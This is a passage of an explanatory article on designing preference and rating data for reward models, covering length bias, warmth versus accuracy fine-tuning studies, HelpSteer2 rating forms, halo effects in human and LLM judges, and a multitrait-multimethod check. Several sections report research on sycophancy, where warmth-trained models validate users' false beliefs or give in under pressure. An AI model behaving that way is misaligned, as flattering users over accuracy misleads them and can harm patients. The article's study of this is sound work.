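*JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the winners in 17 preference datasets with measured attributes of the responses. In every dataset, the more correct response won more than half the time. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) used a mixed-effects regression, which can account for repeated judgments by the same person. Responses with more reasoning and nuance were more likely to get the highest score in a conversation, with a weight of 1.04 (interval 0.89 to 1.19). In unguided conversations the weight was 0.77. These results don't show that raters were rewarding accuracy, because a carefully reasoned response can still be wrong.

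The results are worse in medicine, where errors are harder to spot and more dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on a rubric. Preferred answers tended to do worse on the parts of the rubric that mattered most for safety, whether the case descriptions were short or long. The missed-dose pair shows the same pattern. A developer of a medical chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that a positive weight on accuracy in general conversation carries over to her own labels.

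### Length as a stand-in for completeness

Length is easy to measure, and it often predicts the winner. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed people's ratings on features of the responses, holding constant the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31). Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. The researchers had also surveyed the participants about their priorities, but didn't ask about length, the strongest predictor.

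Raters may pick longer answers for their completeness rather than their length, since longer answers usually cover more. In the same regression, length counted for more when the prompt was longer, which fits this explanation because longer prompts often ask for more. *DecipherPref* (Hu et al., 2023) analysed human judgments of summaries and found that excessive brevity was consistently among the least favoured features, along with made-up facts and off-topic content. Hosking and colleagues found that overall marks rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

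To separate the two explanations, a developer needs a measure of completeness that doesn't depend on length, such as the share of an expert's checklist that each response covers. Suppose raters give completeness a weight of 0.6 and length no weight, and the two have a correlation of 0.7. A linear regression on length alone will give length a weight of 0.42, but that weight will fall to zero once the developer adds completeness. If the weight on length stays well above zero in real data, raters may be rewarding padding, or the checklist may be too crude to capture everything useful in the longer answers.

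Preferred answers may well be padded. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, the winning clinical answers were longer than the losing ones even where they were no safer. But some of those longer answers may have been more complete, since an answer can be more complete without being safer.

The effect of length also varies between datasets. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. Length alone would therefore predict the winner poorly, though it could still have an effect once other features are held constant. In JudgeProfile, choosing the more verbose response would match 79% of the labels in one dataset, Nectar, but only 27% in another, PPE Best-of-K. These two datasets differ in what the labels were meant to capture and in how their makers paired the responses. A developer should therefore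 measure the weight of length in her own data before correcting for it. These findings are about labels, and a reward model trained on them could rely on length more or less than the raters did.

### Warmth, empathy and accuracy

A developer who wants a kinder chatbot needs to know whether making it kinder will make it less accurate. The two main studies of this question disagree, and both examined language models after further training rather than preference labels or reward models trained on human preferences.

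Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five language models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) using the rewritten responses. On four sets of questions with checkable answers, fine-tuning for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a higher range than the average, 10 to 30 points.

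They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They measured it with an automatic score that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer, but neither the score nor the ratings measured empathy itself.

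Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether shorter answers or fine-tuning in general could explain the errors. The warm models did write shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The researchers conclude that warmth probably caused the errors.

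What they didn't test was fine-tuning on the original responses, with the tone left alone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this control. They rebuilt the dataset from the same public source at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each. One version of each model learned from the original responses, and another from rewrites made with the same warmth instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. The conversations and training settings were identical. Here are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points and averaged over the models in each study, on three sets of questions that both studies used:

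| Questions | Ibrahim and colleagues, warm | Shi and colleagues, warm | Shi and colleagues, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −4.9 | −6.7 | −7.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −8.4 | −5.7 | −7.0 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −8.6 | −5.3 | −5.0 |

The original wording hurt performance about as much as the warm wording. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the warm version did better in four, worse in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the task. The training data were long conversations on many topics, while the tests were mostly single factual questions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a smaller loss of the same kind. Neutral fine-tuning lowered a language model's accuracy from 55.6% to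 53.9%, while a model trained to be sycophantic scored 54.9%.

Shi and colleagues measured empathy more directly. An LLM judge scored the models' answers to counselling questions out of 5. With warm wording, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek's from 3.55 to 4.49, while Qwen's barely changed. With the original wording, all three scores fell. They also trained several automatic evaluators of empathy and checked them against human ratings of responses to the same question. Most of them also scored the warm models higher than the originals, although their scores for Qwen were less consistent. Compared with the right control, warm wording made two of the models clearly more empathetic, with little or no extra loss of accuracy on these questions.

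But other results in the same paper suggest that warmth can do harm. When the team instructed GPT-4o-mini to be very warm, without any fine-tuning, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Mismatched training data can't explain that drop, although the scoring required an exact match and may have penalised some correct but chattier answers. The same instruction cut Llama's score on medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised its score on arithmetic problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt helped it organise its work. In a separate experiment, a model's factual recall and honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. That was a single training run on one model, with no neutral version for comparison.

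The team also fine-tuned models on a smaller dataset chosen to resemble the tests. This time, warm wording did little harm to factual accuracy, but scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points. A second version of the dataset used a firm tone for corrections, a professional one for medical questions and a warm one for emotional support. All three models scored higher on MASK when trained on this version than on the uniformly warm one. This supports matching the tone to the question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because the second version also gave the models examples of firm correction to learn from.

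### How both findings could be true

The form of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where a model can't soften a correction or offer reassurance instead. Ibrahim and colleagues asked open-ended questions and found the largest effects when users were sad or mistaken. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four of their five warm models did about as well as before. Fine-tuning on chat data could therefore lower accuracy in general, and warmth could lower it further when a correct answer means disagreeing with someone.

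This does not explain why the cold models, which also learned from chat data, lost little accuracy. They were larger than the models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned, with at least 32 billion parameters compared with about 8 billion. Shi and colleagues trained on far more conversations and at a higher learning rate, which could have done more damage. Cold rewriting makes answers more direct, and training on direct answers might offset some of the harm from the mismatch. To help separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune the same models on original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, then ask them open-ended questions with and without a false belief.

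Warmth is also different from empathy. Warmth is a friendly manner, while empathy means recognising what someone is going through and responding to it, which a chatbot can do in one plain sentence. The automatic warmth score matched people's judgments of which of two responses was more empathetic only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o matched them 78% of the time. A high warmth score is therefore poor evidence of empathy. The score was meant to measure warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had human ratings to support that use, though Shi and colleagues treat the low agreement on empathy as a weakness of the score.

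To make responses warmer, the rewriting prompt in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) asks for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, informal language and an inclusive "we" all at once. The journal version dropped "empathetic" from the title. A model trained on this mixture might learn to validate users' beliefs along with their feelings. In the missed-dose example, the model can show empathy by telling the patient that it is natural to worry, without changing its advice about the interval between doses. It would also be warm to tell her that she is right to take the next tablet now, but that could hurt her.

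Shi and colleagues tried a prompt closer to the first reply. They instructed the model to acknowledge feelings briefly when a topic was sensitive, correct mistakes directly and never sacrifice accuracy for warmth. With this prompt instead of a plain one, Llama's TriviaQA score rose from 66.4% to 69.6% and its counselling score from 3.47 to 3.64. GPT-4o-mini also kept its accuracy, but its counselling score fell from 3.67 to 3.35. A chatbot can become more empathetic without becoming less accurate, but a prompt that achieves this with one model may fail with another.

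Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, and that fine-tuning may then amplify what models learned from those raters. To test whether the labels reflect this preference, researchers would need to run a regression on pairs in which the warmer answer is often the less accurate one. Experts would check the facts, and a separate group of people would rate the empathy.

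## Collecting a separate judgment for each quality

For such a regression, a developer needs people or language models to judge accuracy, empathy and completeness separately, and must design the form they fill in. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, is a useful example because its makers published their full instructions to raters. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe how about 1,000 American raters scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The published dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts.

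### Which qualities to name and how to define them

It makes sense for a rating form to list the qualities that the developer would act on separately. She would fix a wrong interval, a missing warning and a curt tone in different ways, so the form for the missed-dose answers needs separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and warmth.

She also has to decide how finely to divide them. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric holistic if it asks for one overall judgment, analytic if it scores several dimensions, and atomic if it breaks quality down into yes-or-no statements. Warmth suits a graded scale, but accuracy can often be checked with yes-or-no statements. For example, a pharmacist can check whether an answer "gives the correct interval before the next dose" without forming an opinion of the whole answer.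 However, someone has to write such statements for each prompt.

HelpSteer2's definitions overlap. The instructions describe helpfulness as "overall quality rating", so a rater who follows them should let correctness affect her helpfulness mark. They also put correctness and completeness on one scale, where a 2 can mean that a response contains some false information or that it misses some details. Response A, which gives a wrong interval, and response B, which omits a warning, could therefore both get a 2, but the form also included separate tick boxes for incorrect information and missing key information, which would distinguish them.

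Verbosity has a cleaner definition. Raters score how succinct or verbose each response is relative to what the prompt asked for. They disregard whether the length comes from repetition or useful detail, so a high score doesn't mean the response is good or bad.

The correlations largely follow these definitions:

| Attribute | Agreement between raters at first | Agreement in the published data | Correlation with helpfulness |
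|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement here is measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on coherence is low partly because the responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

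Correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness, which gives a variance inflation factor of about 9. The correlation between the two was lower, at 0.853, in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose because almost all the newer responses were coherent, which made factual correctness more important. Averaging may also have contributed, since HelpSteer had one rater per response and the newer dataset averages three, which removes some of the random error that lowers correlations.

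The rise in agreement also has more than one cause. The team clarified the instructions, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. They also kept only the three most similar sets of marks for each response, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the remaining samples because their helpfulness marks differed too much. In all, the team and its vendor discarded about half of the ratings. Such filtering raises agreement even if the remaining marks are no more valid.

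### When one word means different things to different raters

Suppose five people rate response A for helpfulness. Three take "helpful" to mean supportive and give the response a 4, while the other two take the word to mean informative and give the response a 1. If the developer keeps only the three closest ratings, she gets perfect agreement but loses the evidence that her question was ambiguous.

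Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to check whether a rater has a stable opinion. The developer can repeat a question on another day, reword it, swap the order of the two responses, or ask several questions about the same underlying value and check whether the answers are consistent.

The researchers tried the rewording check on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The analysis covered 100 raters but only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent.

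The less consistent half of raters also rated the prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

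None of the four checks can detect when raters understand a word differently, because each check compares a person's answers only with her own other answers. The 18.6% therefore reflects unstable ratings and doesn't measure how often raters disagree about what a criterion means.

To find differences in meaning, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, running factor analyses in different groups of raters, or testing for differential item functioning. In this last method, which comes from psychometrics, researchers match people who score alike overall and look for items on which their groups still differ. The developer could take two groups of raters who mark most responses similarly and examine the responses they mark differently. If those are mostly supportive answers with little information, the groups probably read "helpful" differently.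 She could then drop the word and ask separately whether the answer tells the patient what to do and whether it responds to the patient's worry.

### Rating each response or comparing the two

Once the questions are clear, raters can answer them by scoring each response or choosing between the two. HUMAINE, a study of people's preferences between chatbots, asked people to choose on each of four dimensions.

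Unlike a choice between two answers, marks can show that both are bad, and they can be compared across prompts. The advantage of a choice is that it doesn't depend on how severe the rater is. If one pharmacist marks everything a point lower than her colleagues do, that doesn't change which answer she chooses.

Comparisons can also pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons that Nvidia collected alongside the HelpSteer2 marks. After marking both responses, each rater chose one as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote why. In about 27% of tasks the two responses had the same helpfulness mark, yet in 45.5% of those ties the raters' combined choices favoured one response. Across all tasks, the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness marks. However, the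 raters had just given those marks, so their choices weren't independent of them.

The team then used both kinds of data to train reward models from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters. After they removed pairs with conflicting or evenly balanced judgments, 7,118 comparisons remained, of which they used 6,766 for training. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better response is already labelled:

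| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Marks for helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Marks for all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness marks first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on marks beat the best one trained only on comparisons by 0.3 points, too small a gap to mean much on a test of this size. Using the strength of preference added 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information the raters gave, and that the two kinds of data complement each other.

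But RewardBench tests overall judgments, so the experiment can't show whether raters separate accuracy from warmth better when they mark responses or when they compare them. Without a test of this, marks seem better for accuracy, which has an outside standard, and comparisons for warmth, which doesn't. HelpSteer2 used a method between the two. Its raters marked the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which the paper reports gave better-calibrated marks.

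### The same rater for every quality or different raters

Having one person judge every quality saves time, because she reads each response only once. The developer can also use her judgments to estimate how she weighs the qualities. However, her general impression of a response can influence her judgment of each quality, which is known as the halo effect.

HelpSteer2 allows a rough calculation of how much the raters' errors overlap. If individual raters agree about helpfulness at 0.79, the average of three raters should correlate at about 0.92 with the average of three others. If errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the averages for the two attributes would also correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The averages, which came from the same raters, correlate at 0.94, so the raters must have made some of the same errors on both. Halo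 is one explanation. Another is that a rater who wrongly believes response A gives the right interval will honestly mark it too high on both.

If different people rate each quality, one person's general impression of a response can't affect its marks on more than one quality. The marks may still be correlated if, for example, confident wording impresses all the raters. To find out how much the choice of raters matters, a developer can have some people judge every quality of a few hundred responses and others judge only one. If the correlation between accuracy and warmth were 0.7 when the same person gave both marks and 0.4 when different people did, the drop would suggest that much of the original correlation came from using the same rater. Accuracy may need its own raters anyway, since few people who can judge warmth can also check a drug dose.

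Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges with human essay markers by measuring how strongly each marker's scores for different traits remained correlated after statistical adjustment. The LLM judges averaged 0.26, while the human markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. But when the researchers calibrated people and LLM judges together, the same human markers had correlations between 0.36 and 0.59, and on both sets of essays, no LLM judge showed more halo than the human marker with the higher correlation. The researchers warn against comparing these figures between studies that use different calibrations, so we can't tell from these results whether people or language models are more prone to halo.

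UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 rated several aspects of each response. Using GPT-4 is faster and cheaper than hiring 1,000 people, though the model provider's terms may restrict commercial use. Reward models trained on such data can be strong. Wang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4-generated data scored 90.8 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. The larger model did better in the category that requires telling a great answer from a good one, scoring 80.3 against 76.8.

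Those scores may be too high for models trained on GPT-4's judgments, because GPT-4 also supplied some of the test labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares its best model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. In that category, the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the test subsets with human labels, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points on the subsets with GPT-4 labels. The paper suggests the shared source of labels as one possible explanation.

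Language models also have trouble reproducing human marks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive LLM judges on a sample of 90 HelpSteer2 responses. The judges gave the same mark as the human raters between 39% and 55% of the time, while a baseline that didn't use the responses matched 60% of the time. The LLM judges had a reworded rubric, and some of the mismatch may come from using the scale differently. Even so, an LLM judge's mark for correctness may not mean the same as a person's.

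### All the criteria at once or one at a time

An LLM judge can assess a whole rubric in one pass, or a developer can send it a separate request for each criterion. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that can read both images and text, found that a judge assessing all the criteria together was more likely to favour the same response on every one, even though the prompt told it to keep its judgments separate. Halo would produce the same pattern.

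*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined how a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria on the list. In one example, the judge gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it considered each criterion alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it considered them together. Interference can therefore widen the gap between scores as well as narrow it.

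The researchers compared judging criteria separately with judging them together on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with about 11 criteria each, of which they used at most ten. For Qwen3-32B, the largest judge they tested, 11% of verdicts differed between the two methods. Only 36% of conversations kept the same verdict on every criterion, roughly what would be expected if changes at that rate were scattered across the conversations. Random variation can't explain the changes, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the team repeated a request. The changes were larger with longer lists. On a set of scientific questions scored on a five-point scale, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the verdicts.

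Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA) trains a judge to assess each criterion in a list as it would assess that criterion alone. The judge first writes an analysis of every criterion, and a program splits the text into one part per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each part with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training, which needs no human labels, moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, while a second term in the training objective preserves the format of the answer.

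On the scientific questions, SARA raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's single and joint verdicts from 77% to 91%. The share of answers with no changed verdicts rose from 22% to 59%. SARA didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where agreement fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.1%. Trained judges also wrote more. Qwen3-8B's average HealthBench output grew from 405 tokens (pieces of words) to 611.

More consistent verdicts aren't always more accurate. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a reference on HealthBench. After training, three of the four judges agreed with it slightly more often when they assessed criteria together, but Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 77% to 73%. Before training, two of the four agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they assessed criteria together than when they assessed them one at a time. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria sometimes provide useful context.

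Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two approaches against human labels, using 5,003 verdicts from nine sets of test material, and found little overall difference in accuracy. Of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), 16 showed that the two approaches were within five points of each other, seven were inconclusive and four showed a clear difference. Judging the qualities together raised two judges' accuracy by about 6 points on learners' essays, but lowered one judge's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and another's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2.

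Judging singly took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much, mainly because a judge has to write something about each criterion either way:

| LLM judge | Verdicts that differed between the two approaches | Verdicts that changed when the same request was rerun | Cost of judging singly | Cost of judging together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | $1.84 | $1.01 |
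| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Reruns of about a tenth of the material suggest that ordinary variation accounts for more than half of the differences between the two approaches. In that sample, changing the approach altered an extra 3.5% to 10.3% of verdicts.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, has less favourable results for separate requests. It scored 12 judges by macro-F1, which averages accuracy on each type of verdict so that common types don't dominate. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate requests lowered the score by 3.0 points. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. Asking for explanations in separate requests harmed judgments of truthfulness most, lowering their score by 4.6 points.

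Someone trying to separate qualities also needs to consider whether a judge's errors tend to go the same way on different criteria. Two sets of verdicts can be equally accurate while only one has errors of this kind, which make the responses' accuracy and warmth look more alike than they are. At less than twice the price of judging the criteria together, judging one at a time is a reasonable default. It is worth testing this without explanations, and running a sample both ways to compare the correlations between criteria. All these experiments used LLM judges. With human raters, the nearest equivalent is to have them judge a whole batch of responses for accuracy before going back to judge warmth.

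### Ties and questions that do not apply

Wang and colleagues required Nvidia's raters to prefer one response unless neither was valid, to discourage neutral choices and encourage raters to look harder for small differences. After the team averaged and rounded the choices, 22% of the samples still showed no preference, so the team excluded them from training.

A forced choice is easier to defend for overall quality than for a single criterion, because two answers may be equal on that criterion. For example, both may give the same interval between doses. A rater who has to say which is more accurate may well pick the one she likes better. If she likes it for its warmth, the forced choice adds a link between accuracy and warmth to the data. Ties on single criteria are informative, and a developer can keep them in a Bradley-Terry analysis by counting each tie as half a win for each response.

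A tie is different from a question that doesn't apply. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange very different scores, and judged that 25 involved content, such as greetings and thanks, that gave no plausible basis for a preference. Someone asked to score the accuracy of "Hello" might pick a number at random.

Raters also need a way to say that they can't tell, so that a person who doesn't know the right interval doesn't have to call the two answers equally accurate. On HelpSteer2's form, raters reported how confident they were about correctness and could indicate when they couldn't verify key information. "Equal", "not applicable" and "can't tell" should be three separate answers, because only "equal" is a measurement and the other two are missing data. If many raters choose "can't tell" for accuracy, the developer probably needs expert raters.

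Giving LLM judges the option to abstain may not be enough. In Rao and Callison-Burch's single-criterion runs, the three judges each abstained in between 12 and 29 of the 5,003 verdicts.

### Whether to keep an overall choice

A developer who collects separate judgments still needs the overall choice, even though dropping it would save money, because she uses it to estimate how much raters care about each quality. She can also use it to check whether her list is missing a quality. If the judgments of accuracy, completeness and warmth together predict the overall choice poorly, the raters may be responding to something she didn't name, or the separate judgments may be too noisy.

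The Nvidia results give another reason to keep an overall judgment. The instructions defined helpfulness as overall quality, and the reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the one trained on all five attributes. Adding overall comparisons improved it further. Separate ratings can show a developer what is wrong with an answer, but in this test they didn't make the reward model better at picking the preferred answer.

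Asking raters for a reason along with their choice is cheaper than asking for a full set of marks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained models to write the raters' justifications before giving a verdict. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model of the same type that gave only the verdict. The written reasons may still be useful for auditing. If a rater praises response A's "accurate advice" when the advice is wrong, an auditor can spot the mistake, which her choice alone would have hidden.

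The order of the questions also matters. Nvidia's raters marked five attributes before making their overall choice, which may have inflated the weight of those attributes in that choice. In Hosking and colleagues' study, checking for errors first inflated the weight of errors. If raters make the overall choice first, they may adjust their marks to justify it. Using different people for the two tasks avoids both problems. A developer who can't afford this for every response can do it for a random sample and check whether the weights change.

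## Checking the judgments with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose a developer has separate scores for empathy, accuracy and completeness, some from people and some from an LLM judge. Before training on them, she needs to know whether they measure three qualities or one general impression. She can't tell from a high correlation between the human scores for empathy and accuracy, because either halo or a real link between the two qualities could produce it. Campbell and Fiske proposed comparing that correlation with those between other pairs of scores, which may differ in quality, method or both.

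### The blocks of the matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM) has a row and a column for every combination of quality and method. Three qualities and two methods make six sets of scores, with 15 correlations between them. In this invented example, a panel of people and an LLM judge have each scored the same 300 answers to medical questions:

| | Empathy, human | Accuracy, human | Completeness, human | Empathy, judge | Accuracy, judge | Completeness, judge |
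|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, human | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Accuracy, human | 0.40 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Completeness, human | 0.42 | 0.60 | (0.75) | | | |
| Empathy, judge | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.38 | (0.90) | | |
| Accuracy, judge | 0.42 | **0.48** | 0.46 | 0.80 | (0.90) | |
| Completeness, judge | 0.44 | 0.47 | **0.45** | 0.82 | 0.90 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between one set of scores and a repeat of the same measurement. The bold numbers, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal, are correlations between the two methods' scores for the same quality. The triangle above them shows the correlations between different qualities when people did the scoring (0.40, 0.42 and 0.60), and the triangle to their right shows the corresponding correlations for the judge (0.80, 0.82 and 0.90).

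The six numbers around the bold diagonal are correlations between different qualities scored by different methods, such as people's marks for empathy and the judge's scores for accuracy. They are the baseline for the rest of the matrix. If the qualities were unrelated and the methods had nothing in common, all six would be close to zero.

Campbell and Fiske calculated correlations across people, but here they are calculated across responses, so the choice of responses matters. If nearly all the responses are equally good in some respect, correlations involving that quality will be low however well the raters judge it. Campbell and Fiske considered this most harmful when it affects some qualities more than others. HelpSteer2's marks for coherence would have this problem because nearly all of them are high. A developer who plans to use preference labels can also calculate the correlations from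 differences between paired responses, which removes the effect of anything the two responses share, such as a difficult prompt.

### What counts as a different method

Ideally, there should be no prior reason to expect two methods to share variance. Where that is impossible, Campbell and Fiske advise making the methods as diverse as possible, for instance by using observers with different roles or different scoring procedures. Human raters and an LLM judge are different observers, but if both follow the same rubric, they share its wording. A pharmacist's check against the leaflet is a more independent measure of accuracy, because it needn't involve an impression of the whole answer. For empathy, a developer could ask patients whether they felt understood. Asking the same raters to choose between responses they have already rated changes the method much less, because the same impressions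 shape both the ratings and the choices.

Correlations between similar methods can overstate convergent validity, as one of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows. The same observers rated people's popularity during a group discussion and again during role play, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. But when the researchers measured popularity by asking participants whom they would choose as friends, the results correlated with the observers' ratings at only 0.25 and 0.24.

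Two LLM judges from one model family are in much the same position as those observers. If they make the same mistakes, their accuracy scores will correlate strongly, but one judge's empathy scores will also correlate with the other's accuracy scores. In Campbell and Fiske's account, shared method variance raises every correlation in the block, including the validity diagonal. The developer can still learn something from the gap between the diagonal and the correlations around it, but not from its height.

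Judges from different companies are a better choice, though still not fully independent. Contreras (2026) points out in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that combining several judges does not reduce a bias they all share.

### The four tests

The most basic requirement is that the correlations on the validity diagonal are significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. All three correlations meet it. The lowest, 0.45 for completeness, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.54 with 300 independent responses. These values are also respectable by the standards of psychology. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best personality ratings available, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.46 for the four best traits.

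The other three tests concern discriminant validity. Two of them compare each number on the diagonal with correlations between different qualities:

| Quality | Agreement between people and the judge | Highest correlation with another quality, different method | Highest correlation with another quality, both from people | Highest correlation with another quality, both from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
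| Empathy | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Completeness | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A measure should agree better with another method's measure of the same quality than with that method's measures of other qualities. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this test, though they admit it may seem too obvious to need stating. Empathy passes by 0.11 over the nearest competing measure, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.17. Accuracy passes by 0.01 and completeness fails by 0.02, but 300 responses are too few to distinguish either margin from zero. This suggests that the two methods agree about something in accuracy and completeness but don't distinguish those qualities from each other.

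Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, and the same people took objective measures of both. The peer ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.46 with the objective measure of intelligence and the same correlation with the objective measure of effort, even though the two objective measures were almost unrelated to each other (0.10). The two peer ratings had a correlation of 0.66, which Campbell and Fiske attribute to a considerable halo effect.

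A harder test requires a measure to agree more closely with another method's measure of the same quality than with its own method's measures of other qualities. The human ratings of empathy pass, because they correlate more closely with the judge's empathy scores (0.55) than with the human ratings of the other two qualities (0.40 and 0.42). The human ratings of accuracy and completeness fail because they correlate more closely with each other (0.60) than with the judge's scores for the same qualities. The judge's scores fail for all three qualities. Its accuracy scores correlate with its completeness scores (0.90) as closely as they would with a repeat of themselves, which Campbell and Fiske count as grounds for rejecting a measure.

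They thought failing this comparison was probably normal for psychological measures, so failing it doesn't make the scores worthless. The judge's empathy scores still correlate more strongly with people's empathy ratings than with their accuracy ratings. But a developer who trained a reward model on the judge's three scores would be giving it almost the same score three times.

The remaining requirement is that the qualities are related in the same pattern everywhere, and in this example they are. Empathy and accuracy have the lowest correlation, and accuracy and completeness the highest, whether the scores come from people, from the judge or from one of each. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this similarity, which is the correlation between two methods' lists of correlations. The index is above 0.99 for people and the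 judge, but with three qualities each list contains only three numbers, so a high value is weak evidence.

The index also doesn't measure how high the correlations are, so Marsh and colleagues compare the average correlations too, which are 0.47 for people and 0.84 for the judge. The judge ranks the relationships between the qualities as people do, but it barely distinguishes one quality from another.

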